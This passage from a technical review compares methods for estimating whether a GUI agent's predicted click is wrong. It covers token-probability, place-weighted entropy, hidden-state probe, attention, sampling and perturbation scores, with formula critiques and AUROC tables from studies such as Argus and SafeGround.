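a_{\text{right}} = \frac{s_{p+1} + \dots + s_9}{9-p},
$$

and the score, which is higher for more confident clicks, is

$$
\text{PSS} = 4.5 \cdot \frac{p\,|a_{\text{left}}| + (9-p)\,|a_{\text{right}}|}{9} \cdot m .
$$

A peak at 0 or 9 has only one side, so Tao and colleagues use twice the absolute average slope across all ten digits, multiplied by $m$.

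Unfortunately, this formula doesn't measure smoothness. The steps from $v_0$ up to the peak always add up to $m - v_0$, whatever happens in between, and the same is true on the other side. The score therefore simplifies to

$$
\text{PSS} = \begin{cases} m\left(m - \dfrac{v_0 + v_9}{2}\right) & \text{if } 1 \le p \le 8 \\[2ex] \dfrac{2}{9}\, m\, |v_9 - v_0| & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } 9. \end{cases}
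$$

The score no longer depends on the probabilities of the digits next to the most probable one, unless one of those neighbours is 0 or 9. A model that gives probability 0.6 to the digit 6 scores 0.36 whether it gives the remaining 0.4 to 7 or to 2.

The formula also gives lower scores to coordinates near the edges of the screen. Tao and colleagues call the values logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities), but their reported averages of 0.25 to 0.66 suggest that they used probabilities. In that case, a digit predicted with complete certainty scores 1 if it is a middle digit and only 0.22 if it is a 0 or a 9. Coordinates in the outer tenth of the screen, where menu bars, taskbars and scroll bars usually are, start with 0 or 9.

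### Near misses, wrong icons and clicks on nothing

Tao and colleagues also sorted clicks into correct ones and three kinds of error. A "biased hallucination" lands outside the target box but within a set distance of it. A "misleading hallucination" lands on or near another icon, and a "confusion hallucination" lands near no icon.

To tell these apart, they placed random icons on Windows wallpapers, so they knew every icon's position. They tested two small GUI models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B. A substantial share of the errors were near misses, and few were clicks on nothing. But the sorting rule checks the distance to the target first, so a click on a neighbouring icon can count as a near miss. The click on "Copy Relative Path" three pixels below the right row would be labelled "biased", even though it runs a different command.

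The original ScreenSpot has boxes only for targets, so Tao and colleagues had to merge the last two kinds of error. The table lists average scores on this dataset with and without their proposed cropping method. Standard deviations range from 0.24 to 0.33.

| Model | Correct clicks | Near misses | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
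| ShowUI-2B, cropped | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| UGround-V1-2B, cropped | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Tao and colleagues report significance tests but no AUROC. If the scores were normally distributed, these averages and spreads would imply an AUROC for separating correct clicks from "other errors" of about 0.76 for UGround-V1-2B, 0.66 for ShowUI-2B and 0.52 for Qwen2-VL-7B. It isn't clear that the new score adds anything to ordinary perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token), which also put the four types of response in the expected order. Perplexity averaged 1.12 for correct clicks, 1.17 for near misses, 1.30 for wrong icons and 1.33 for clicks on nothing.

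The score did not differ significantly between correct clicks and near misses. Tao and colleagues conclude that in a near miss the model has identified the right element but aimed slightly badly. That is plausible, but the score was unlikely to separate the two cases anyway, because it uses only the leading digits, which are usually the same in both.

Their remedy, Context-Aware Cropping, crops the screenshot to 80% of its width and height around the model's first prediction, then asks the model again. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.0% for ShowUI-2B, from 77.7% to 79.1% for UGround-V1-2B and from 47.7% to 53.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B. But on mobile icons, UGround-V1-2B fell from 72.0% to 66.4%. The crop enlarges the target's share of the image by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 4 for each step of Iterative Narrowing.

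Cropping the screenshots made the confidence score less useful for telling correct clicks from other errors. For UGround-V1-2B, the average score rose by 0.21 for other errors but by only 0.14 for correct clicks, which lowers the implied AUROC from about 0.76 to 0.67. A threshold chosen on full screenshots would accept many more wrong clicks on cropped ones.

### Weighting digits by their place value

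Li, Wu and Meng deal with the unequal importance of digits more directly. Their score, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), ignores everything except the coordinate digits and weights each digit's entropy by its place value. Written as a risk score for one coordinate, it is

$$
r_{\text{PACE}} = \frac{\sum_k 10^{\,L-k} H_k}{\sum_k 10^{\,L-k}},
$$

where $L$ is now the number of digits and $k$ counts them from the left. In a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit gets about 90% of the weight.

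Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata illustrate the effect. In a correct click, the units digit had an entropy of 2.29, close to the maximum for ten digits, while the hundreds digit had 0.19. In a wrong click, the hundreds digit had 2.06 and the units digit 0.27. A plain average over the digits makes the correct click look riskier, at 1.41 against 0.92 for the wrong one. PACE reverses the order, with 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one.

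The table gives AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for the three agents that Li, Wu and Meng studied most closely.

| Risk score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average top probability, whole response | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Average entropy, whole response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Average top probability, coordinate digits | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.850 |
| Average entropy, coordinate digits | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
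| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Dropping the other tokens raises the entropy score by 0.034 on average, and weighting digits by their place value adds another 0.022. The exact weights make little difference, since the entropy of the hundreds digits alone averages 0.847 across the three agents, compared with 0.851 for PACE.

Once a click is in roughly the right place, the entropy of its lower digits is more informative than that of its hundreds digit. For 619 EvoCUA-8B clicks that shared their hundreds digits with the centre of the target, Li, Wu and Meng found that entropy had an AUROC of 0.746 for the hundreds digit, 0.812 for the tens and 0.801 for the units. Token probabilities therefore carry information about near misses that a score based on leading digits omits.

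Across eight agents, place weighting improved AUROC by 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro and by 0.066 on ScreenSpot-v2. The gain was probably larger on ScreenSpot-v2 because its targets are larger. On a 1,000-unit grid, the average ScreenSpot target is about 142 units on a side and the average ScreenSpot-Pro target about 26. If clicks fall evenly across the target, a 10-unit shift moves 7% of them off the larger target and 38% off the smaller one. Uncertainty in the tens digit therefore usually doesn't cause a miss on the larger targets, but a plain average gives it the same weight as uncertainty in the hundreds digit.

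PACE can still overstate uncertainty near round numbers. The values 699 and 700 are neighbours but differ in every digit. A model split evenly between them gets the same PACE score as one split evenly between 600 and 700, because all the entropy is in the hundreds digit in both cases. The weighting also requires the model to write each digit as a separate token on a fixed scale. Li, Wu and Meng use the plain average instead for pixel coordinates on screens of different sizes, for fractions, and for models that merge digits into one token.

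PACE also ranks some incorrect clicks among the safest. When it ranked clicks by the agent UI-TARS-7B-DPO on ScreenSpot-Pro, only 40.5% of the safest 5% were correct, compared with 49.8% of the safest half. The first figure is noisy because 5% of the dataset is at most 79 clicks, but an operator using this model would probably gain nothing by allowing only the safest 5% instead of the safest half.

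### Reading the hidden state

A token probability describes only the next token. The hidden state behind it is much richer, with 3,584 numbers per token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and may reflect how cluttered the screen is, what kind of element the instruction describes, or how well the two match. Hidden-state methods try to extract the part that relates to errors. In Argus they work as follows:

1. The model writes its click as usual, and code saves the hidden states from its last layer.
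2. Code averages them over the tokens, which leaves one vector $\mathbf{h}$ per click.
3. Researchers mark each click in the calibration set as right or wrong, using the target boxes.
4. They fit a function that turns $\mathbf{h}$ into a risk score, then apply it to new clicks.

The semantic entropy probe (SEP) is the simplest of these functions. It is a logistic regression, $r = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The original probe predicts how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Kumar and colleagues train it to predict correctness instead, so the name is slightly misleading here. SAPLMA is a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that takes the same vector $\mathbf{h}$ as input.

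The AUROCs of SAPLMA and SEP are within 0.015 of each other in 15 of the 16 combinations of open-weight model and benchmark, so SEP's weighted sum captures nearly all the information that SAPLMA's neural network does. The exception is Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-v2, where SAPLMA scores 0.764 and SEP 0.720.

A probe can do well just by recognising hard items, without learning anything about the individual click. Icons, for example, are much harder to hit than text. A score that only flagged icons would have an AUROC of about 0.68, assuming HyperClick-7B's hit rates in creative software and ScreenSpot-Pro's overall mix of text and icons. Such a score is useful for ranking, but it may not work in software where icons are easy to hit, a question for the later comparison across datasets.

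### Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a click's hidden state is compared with those of correct clicks. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\Sigma_+$ as the mean and covariance of the correct clicks in the calibration set, it is

$$
M_+(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_+)^\top \Sigma_+^{-1} (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_+).
$$

The covariance rescales each direction, so a given deviation counts for less where correct clicks already vary a lot. The relative form, which Kumar and colleagues take from Ren and colleagues (2023), subtracts the same kind of distance from a background set of clicks with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

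$$
M_{\text{rel}}(\mathbf{h}) = M_+(\mathbf{h}) - M_0(\mathbf{h}).
$$

The subtraction raises AUROC from 0.386 to 0.859 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Across the 16 cells, the plain form ranges from 0.386 to 0.581 and is worse than chance in 12. The relative form ranges from 0.681 to 0.863 and beats the plain form by at least 0.18 in every cell.

Most of what makes one hidden state differ from another has nothing to do with whether the click is right. It reflects the program, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the overall size of the activations. Suppose that one direction in the vector reflects how unusual the program is and another reflects whether the model has found the target. A correct click in a rare program and a wrong click in a common one might then have these distances:

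| | Correct click, rare program | Wrong click, common program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from correct clicks | 9 + 0.4 = 9.4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Distance from background | 9 + 0.1 = 9.1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 3 |

The first number in each sum comes from the program and the second from finding the target. The plain distance rates the correct click as riskier because the rare program contributes most of its total. Programs vary as much among correct clicks as in the background, so their contribution cancels in the subtraction. The contribution from finding the target remains because correct clicks vary less in that direction than the background does.

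A shortage of data probably also hurts the plain form. A fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro is about 316 items, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets about 87 of those right. Eighty-seven vectors can't determine a covariance in 3,584 dimensions. They don't vary in most directions, so how much those directions count depends on the numerical fix used to make $\Sigma_+$ invertible. If the background covariance has the same fix, much of this arbitrary contribution cancels too.

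If both sets follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, $M_{\text{rel}}$ is, up to a constant, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the hidden state's likelihood under the background to its likelihood under correct clicks. The relative form therefore compares how well the two distributions fit the hidden state, while the plain form measures how poorly one of them fits.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that first compresses the vector to 100 dimensions and uses a covariance estimate that resists outliers. This version was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.780 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro but 0.386 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on UI-Vision.

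### Scores based on attention

For each token it writes, a model computes attention weights over the earlier tokens in many parallel units called heads, across many layers. Attention-based uncertainty scores use these weights to estimate how much uncertainty about one token should affect others. For example, if the first digit of a number had a low probability, the second may be unreliable even if its own probability is high, because it depends on the first.

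Focus makes that dependence explicit. As Kumar and colleagues implement it, code takes the largest attention weight between each pair of tokens over all layers and heads, and lets each token inherit part of the penalty of the tokens it attends to. In outline,

$$
u_k = -\log p_k(w_k) + 0.9 \sum_{j<k} a_{kj}\, u_j ,
$$

where $a_{kj}$ is the attention from token $k$ to token $j$ and $u_k$ is the accumulated penalty.

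RAUQ uses fewer heads, picking the one in each layer that gives the most attention, on average, to the previous token. It updates a confidence score at each token by combining the token's probability with the previous score, weighted by the attention between the two tokens. It then combines the results from the middle third of the layers. UQAC picks the five heads per layer with the most concentrated attention and passes the log-probabilities back along the chain of tokens those heads connect.

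All three attention scores are reweighted token probabilities, and they perform similarly to the token scores. The best attention score and the best token score differ by at most 0.072 in AUROC in any cell, and by at most 0.012 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B. A coordinate is only a few tokens long, so there are few dependencies between tokens for the attention scores to use. RAUQ uses attention to the previous token of the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model was attending to the right part of the screenshot.

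Attention is also the hardest internal signal to collect. Kumar and colleagues had to add code to each attention layer to recompute the attention weights at every step, then adapt it for POINTS-GUI-G-8B, which has a different underlying language model. They also completed runs of four other attention scores, but only Focus, RAUQ and UQAC reached the top tier, so the results for attention scores look slightly better than they would if the scores had been chosen in advance.

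### Results by family

The table shows the highest AUROC that each family reached in each open-weight cell of Argus.

| Model and family | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token | 0.741 | 0.873 | 0.758 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.740 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hidden state | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
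| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, token | 0.664 | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, attention | 0.736 | 0.806 | 0.788 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, hidden state | 0.764 | 0.889 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, token | 0.715 | 0.780 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, attention | 0.771 | 0.812 | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, hidden state | 0.762 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, token | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
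| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, attention | 0.715 | 0.779 | 0.729 | 0.693 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, hidden state | 0.843 | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.796 |

Hidden-state methods range from 0.762 to 0.889 and average 0.830, compared with averages of 0.773 for attention and 0.754 for token scores. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results inflates every family's scores, but it doesn't explain the gap, since SEP alone, fixed in advance, averages 0.824.

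A hidden-state method has the highest AUROC of all 27 signals in 13 of the 16 cells. In the other three:

- For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UI-Vision, mean token entropy scores 0.816 and SEP 0.815, which is a tie.
- For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on UI-Vision, CoCoA, which combines token probability with agreement among repeated clicks, scores 0.825 against 0.818 for relative Mahalanobis distance.
- For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-v2, a variant called CoCoA-1MCA scores 0.842 and the best hidden-state method only 0.762.

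Only the last of these is a clear loss, and some of the 13 wins are also narrow. SEP's lead for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OSWorld-G is 0.001. When Kumar and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set between 10% and 50%, a CoCoA score led at some sizes in that cell and in two Qwen2.5-VL-72B cells. Hidden-state methods led at every size in the other ten of the 13 cells.

Hidden-state methods do less well on other summaries of the results. By PRR, they lead in 10 of the 16 cells. When each family is scored by the average of its members, they lead in only one, although Kumar and colleagues write in the caption to those figures that hidden-state methods lead in most. Plain Mahalanobis distance lowers the average, so recommending hidden states without naming a method is poor advice.

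Calibration is another weak point, because distances can take extreme values, which makes them hard to convert into probabilities using a small calibration set. On OSWorld-G, expected calibration error exceeded 0.40 for several hidden-state methods, though never for the hidden-state method with the best AUROC.

### The price of labels

Hidden-state methods in Argus need labelled clicks from the target dataset, while token and attention scores need none. Kumar and colleagues' table of requirements lists only hidden states for Mahalanobis distance, but this method needs labels just as the probes do, because it measures distance from the average hidden state for correct clicks.

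A small number of labels can be enough. Calibrated on a tenth of ScreenSpot-v2, about 127 items, SAPLMA still reached 0.848 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B, even though that model would get only about six of those items wrong. The labels have to come from similar screens, at least in these tests. Every ScreenSpot-Pro item has its own screenshot, so the probes' high scores there can't come from seeing the same screen twice, but the calibration and test clicks come from the same 23 applications.

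Argus may not include the strongest token-score method. PACE scores between 0.785 and 0.900 on ScreenSpot-Pro across eight agents without any labels, and the top of that range matches the best probes. But the two studies used different models, and Li, Wu and Meng didn't test hidden-state methods. The closest comparison favours the probes. PACE scores 0.785 and 0.822 for two 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS agents, while SAPLMA, a probe, scores 0.877 for the related UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Until a study tests both methods on the same clicks, PACE is a sensible first choice when there are no labels and the coordinate format suits it, and a probe is probably the better choice when there are a few hundred labels.

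Hidden states may also be useful without labels. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, studied models that draw a box around an object in a photograph. Without using annotated boxes, they fitted a linear map that predicts the model's own box from its hidden state just before it writes the coordinates. At test time, the score is the mismatch between the predicted box and the written one, which is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they don't overlap.

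In three models, the map found the object only 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. But its disagreements with the written box still help to identify boxes drawn around the wrong object. Adding this mismatch to another label-free score raised the share of wrong-object errors caught by reviewing the riskiest fifth of the answers from 50.5% to 60.7%. The share of all errors caught rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%.

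That trade-off could suit a computer-use agent, since clicking the wrong control is often worse than clicking empty space. However, the evidence comes from everyday photographs, where objects are far larger than toolbar icons, and such a coarse map may not distinguish neighboring icons. Cui and colleagues also prompted three of the models for a point instead of a box, which is closer to a click. The mismatch then improved AUROC for all errors by 0.035 on average.

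## Signals from repeated and perturbed predictions

Another way to judge a click is to ask the model for it several times and measure how far the answers scatter. This needs only the predicted coordinates, so it also works for models available only through an API. The answers can differ because the software can draw each token at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities.

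Measuring how far apart a model's predicted clicks land on the screen also avoids a weakness of sequence probability, which is low even when the clicks are spread out but all fall within the correct menu row.

### Counting clusters of clicks

The simplest score of this kind that Kumar and colleagues include in Argus, self-consistency, is the number of groups that an item's five sampled clicks form under their 50-pixel rule. Semantic entropy, which researchers first developed for written answers, also uses the sizes of the groups. With text, the groups are answers that mean the same thing. With clicks, they are answers in the same place. If a share $q_c$ of the samples falls in group $c$, the score is

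$$
r_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c .
$$

Suppose four of the five clicks land around "Copy Path" and one lands in the blank part of the window. The clicks form two groups, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. A split of three and two also gives two groups, but the entropy rises to 0.67. A weighted version of the score also uses each sample's sequence probability.

Five sampled clicks can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so semantic entropy can take at most seven values and self-consistency at most five. Both therefore produce many tied scores.

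The 50-pixel limit is too loose for some screens and too tight for others. The menu rows in the example are 24 pixels high, so a click on "Copy Relative Path" counts as agreeing with a click on "Copy Path". On a button 200 pixels wide, two correct clicks near opposite ends count as a disagreement.

Comparing the samples as text works much worse than self-consistency, because coordinates with similar digits can be far apart on the screen. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld-G, text similarity has an AUROC of 0.503, compared with 0.763 for self-consistency.

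### Rewording the instruction or altering the screenshot

One can also change the input slightly, instead of relying on random draws, and check whether the click moves. Argus includes two such scores. HEDGE gives the model three rewordings of the instruction, groups the resulting clicks, and computes the entropy of the groups. Users can describe the same element in many valid ways (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*), so a click that depends on the exact wording is suspect. IMGHEDGE keeps the instruction and alters the screenshot in three ways: 30% more colour saturation, mild random noise, and JPEG compression at quality 50.

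Kumar and colleagues picked these three alterations from eight candidates because they had the highest AUROCs (0.725, 0.700 and 0.690) in a pilot with 20 items. An AUROC from 20 items has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so the pilot is very weak evidence that these are the best three. All three also leave every element at its original position and size, so a shifted or cropped screenshot might be a more demanding test.

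For the open-weight models, the best sampling score outperforms both perturbation scores in 15 of 16 cells. This may be partly because three clicks can split into groups in only three ways.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. IMGHEDGE reaches 0.875 on ScreenSpot-v2 and 0.821 on OSWorld-G, compared with 0.557 and 0.654 for self-consistency. But Gemini's accuracy was suspiciously low in these runs, so the altered screenshots may expose whatever went wrong rather than ordinary grounding errors.

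### SafeGround's density map

The method in *SafeGround* uses more samples and a finer measure of scatter. It works as follows:

1. The model produces ten clicks at temperature 1.
2. Code divides the image into squares 14 pixels wide and records the share of clicks in each. This is the density map.
3. It drops every square whose density is no more than 0.3 times the highest one, and joins the remaining squares that share an edge into regions.
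4. Each region's score is the average density of its squares. Code ranks the scores as $S_{(1)} \ge S_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge S_{(M)}$ and divides each by their total to get a share $\hat{p}_i$.
5. Three formulas turn the scores and shares into measures of uncertainty, and a weighted sum combines them.

The three measures are top-candidate ambiguity, normalised entropy (which the paper calls informational dispersion) and concentration deficit. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they are, for two or more regions,

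$$
U_{\text{TA}} = 1 - \frac{S_{(1)} - S_{(2)}}{S_{(1)}}, \qquad
U_{\text{IE}} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i \hat{p}_i \log \hat{p}_i, \qquad
U_{\text{CD}} = 1 - \sum_i \hat{p}_i^2 ,
$$

and the combined score is

$$
U_{\text{COM}} = 0.6\,U_{\text{CD}} + 0.2\,U_{\text{IE}} + 0.2\,U_{\text{TA}} .
$$

If there is only one region, the ambiguity is the larger of $1 - S_{(1)}$ and 0.1, and the concentration deficit is 0. The entropy formula divides by zero in this case, but its natural value is 0.

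Suppose six clicks land in one square, three in another and one in a third, and none of the squares touch. The region scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The filter in step 3 would remove the third region, because 0.1 is below 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The table shows the result with and without this filter.

| | All three regions | After the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-candidate ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
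| Normalised entropy | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Concentration deficit | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Combined score | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Removing the stray click raises the normalised entropy, even though the remaining clicks are more concentrated, because the formula divides by the logarithm of the number of regions.

The small squares can make the method overstate uncertainty on large targets. If ten clicks spread along the 240-pixel "Copy Path" row so that no two fall in touching squares, they form ten regions with a score of 0.1 each. The combined score is 0.94, close to the maximum, although every click is correct. Because the method uses average rather than total density, eight clicks spread evenly over four touching squares score 0.2, the same as two clicks in a single square elsewhere, so it treats the two places as equally likely. These problems probably matter less on ScreenSpot-Pro, the only dataset in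 the *SafeGround* experiments, than they would on ScreenSpot-v2, which has larger targets.

### SafeGround's results on ScreenSpot-Pro

The table compares the combined score with a baseline of one minus the average token probability. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is one minus AURC, so higher is better. The baseline doesn't apply to the GUI-Actor models, which don't write coordinates.

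| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, combined score | AUARC, token probability | AUARC, combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5 | 0.758 | 0.806 | 0.644 | 0.658 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.669 | 0.671 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.784 | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.648 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.551 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7 | – | 0.779 | – | 0.716 |
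| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8 | – | 0.816 | – | 0.717 |

The combined score has the higher AUROC for all four models that allow a comparison, but the lead is only about 0.02 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B. With 1,581 items, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.015, so those two leads are weak evidence. By AUARC, GTA1-7B is effectively tied, at 0.5511 with the combined score against 0.5521 without it.

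The baseline is also easy to beat. On other models, PACE outperformed an average token probability by about 0.08 without extra samples, so ten samples may add little to a well-designed token score.

*SafeGround* probably inflates the measured performance of its own score by the way it grades clicks. It grades one click chosen at random from the ten samples, whereas Argus grades the model's most likely click. In the earlier split of six, three and one, if only the six clicks are on the target, the model's main answer is right but a random pick misses 40% of the time. Scatter then causes some of the errors that the score is supposed to predict. Even so, the score does no better than a simpler one in the closest available comparison. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, semantic entropy with five samples reaches 0.814 in Argus, against 0.802 for *SafeGround*'s combined score with ten.

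No single component is best for every model. For GTA1-7B, ambiguity alone scores 0.623 and the other two score 0.592 each. For GUI-Actor-2VL-7B, ambiguity alone scores 0.484, which is worse than chance, while concentration deficit scores 0.789 and the combination 0.816. By their formulas, entropy and concentration deficit are both 0 when all ten clicks form one region, so only ambiguity still varies. This would explain GTA1-7B's results if its clicks usually form one region. But ambiguity can be higher for one region than for two, which may explain its poor score on GUI-Actor-2VL-7B. For example, ten clicks spread evenly over five touching squares have an ambiguity of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for six clicks on one button and three on another. The exact weights matter little, since six other sets of weights gave similar results.

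Increasing the number of samples from five to ten improved both AUROC and AUARC for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but increasing it to 15 added almost nothing. Temperature matters more. For Holo1.5-3B, the combined score's AUROC was 0.682 at temperature 0.3, 0.722 at 0.5, 0.758 at 0.7 and 0.806 at 1. At 0.7 the score only equals the token-probability baseline, and at lower temperatures it is worse. An operator who uses the method at a low temperature to keep clicks stable would make ten calls and get a worse signal than one call provides.

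The AUARC figures from the temperature test are harder to believe. At a temperature of 0.7, the combined score has an AUARC of 0.496, while token probability, with the same AUROC, has 0.644. Lower temperatures produce more tied scores, so the treatment of ties may explain part of the difference.

### Combining agreement with token probability

Samples and token probabilities can complement each other, and hybrid scores use both. In Argus, let $A$ be the share of the five samples within 50 pixels of the model's most likely click, and $C$ the probability that the model gave to that click. The two CoCoA scores are, in outline,

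$$
r_{\text{CoCoA}} = (-\log C)(1 - A), \qquad
r_{\text{1MCA}} = 1 - C \cdot A .
$$

Kumar and colleagues describe the first formula as multiplying by the share of samples that agree, rather than by $1 - A$, but their results don't fit that description. Nearly all the samples seem to have agreed for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the formula as described would rank clicks by sequence probability, which has an AUROC of 0.804, but CoCoA scored 0.509. Multiplying by the share that disagree explains this low score, because the product is then 0 whenever all the samples agree.

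The second formula, CoCoA-1MCA, avoids the problem. Suppose all five samples agree on each of two clicks, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.2. CoCoA gives both clicks a risk of 0, while CoCoA-1MCA gives them risks of 0.1 and 0.8.

Argus also lists CCP among the hybrids, but this score is only the share of samples near the most likely click, or $A$ above. The abbreviation normally stands for claim-conditioned probability, which checks written claims using the probabilities of alternative tokens. Argus's version can't be the same quantity, since Kumar and colleagues also compute it for API-only models that return no token probabilities. Its results are therefore evidence about agreement between clicks, not about claim-conditioned probability.

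This share improves on self-consistency because it is measured against the click the agent will actually make. If the most likely click is on one button and all five samples are on another, self-consistency gives the lowest risk score because the samples form a single group, while the share near that click is 0. For the API-only models, the share has a higher AUROC than self-consistency in 11 of 12 cells and is the best of the eight available signals in six. For GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-v2, its AUROC is 0.798, compared with 0.678 for self-consistency.

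*UI-Zoomer* similarly combines agreement among sampled clicks with token-level confidence, and it crops and enlarges the screenshot only when the result indicates uncertainty.

The table gives the highest AUROC that each family reached in each open-weight cell of Argus.

| Model and family | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sampling | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.769 | 0.783 |
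| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perturbation | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hybrid | 0.736 | 0.865 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, sampling | 0.733 | 0.505 | 0.776 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, perturbation | 0.674 | 0.735 | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, hybrid | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, sampling | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.806 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, perturbation | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.728 |
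| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, hybrid | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, sampling | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.614 | 0.673 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, perturbation | 0.598 | 0.614 | 0.570 | 0.583 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, hybrid | 0.738 | 0.780 | 0.724 | 0.699 |

Hidden-state scores average 0.830, hybrid scores 0.782, token scores 0.754, sampling scores 0.729 and perturbation scores 0.678. The best hybrid beats the best sampling score in all 16 model-dataset pairs, but it beats the best token score in only 10. For most of these models, token probability therefore contributes more to the hybrid than sampling does. The exception is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for which sampling scores beat token scores on all four datasets.

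Combining two signals doesn't reliably help. Kumar and colleagues averaged pairs of standardised scores, such as those from a hidden-state probe and self-consistency. In the open-weight cells, the average beat the best single signal in 19 of 64 attempts.

### When the model repeats the same wrong click

Scatter cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every prediction. For example, a model that misinterprets an icon may click on it every time. Such errors are probably common. Tao and colleagues describe the misses of GUI models as systematic, and *BAMI Training Free Bias Mitigation in GUI Grounding* (2026) names missing knowledge and built-in biases among the common causes of failure. *SafeGround* acknowledges that its measure may be less informative for highly deterministic models.

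A small number of samples makes this worse. If the model puts a probability $p$ on one target, all $K$ samples select it with probability $p^K$. For five samples, that is 3% when $p$ is 0.5, 59% when it is 0.9 and 95% when it is 0.99. Five samples can therefore distinguish a $p$ of 0.5 from 0.9, but they do little to distinguish 0.9 from 0.99. Token probabilities show that difference directly.

POINTS-GUI-G-8B, the most accurate of the open-weight models, seems to repeat the same wrong clicks when resampled. Its best sampling score is worse than its best token score on every dataset. On ScreenSpot-Pro, self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.621. If all five samples agreed on every correct click, they would also have agreed on 76% of the wrong ones. Changing the input helps no more than resampling does, since HEDGE and IMGHEDGE score 0.602 and 0.614. On the same clicks, the best token score reaches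 0.780 and a hidden-state probe reaches 0.881, so many of these errors can be detected from the model's token scores or hidden states even though its clicks hardly move.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a more extreme version on ScreenSpot-v2, where it gets 45.2% of the items right but self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.507 and the share near the main click 0.508. The standard deviations across the 50 random splits were 0.004 and 0.005, far smaller than for most other cells, which suggests that nearly every item had the same score. A fault in how the model or the surrounding code handles coordinates would produce this pattern, because it would move every sample to the same wrong place. It would also fit the model's unexplained low accuracy on this easy dataset. An operator who relied on agreement would think the agent was certain of every click, even though more than half were wrong.

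### Chance-level results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B

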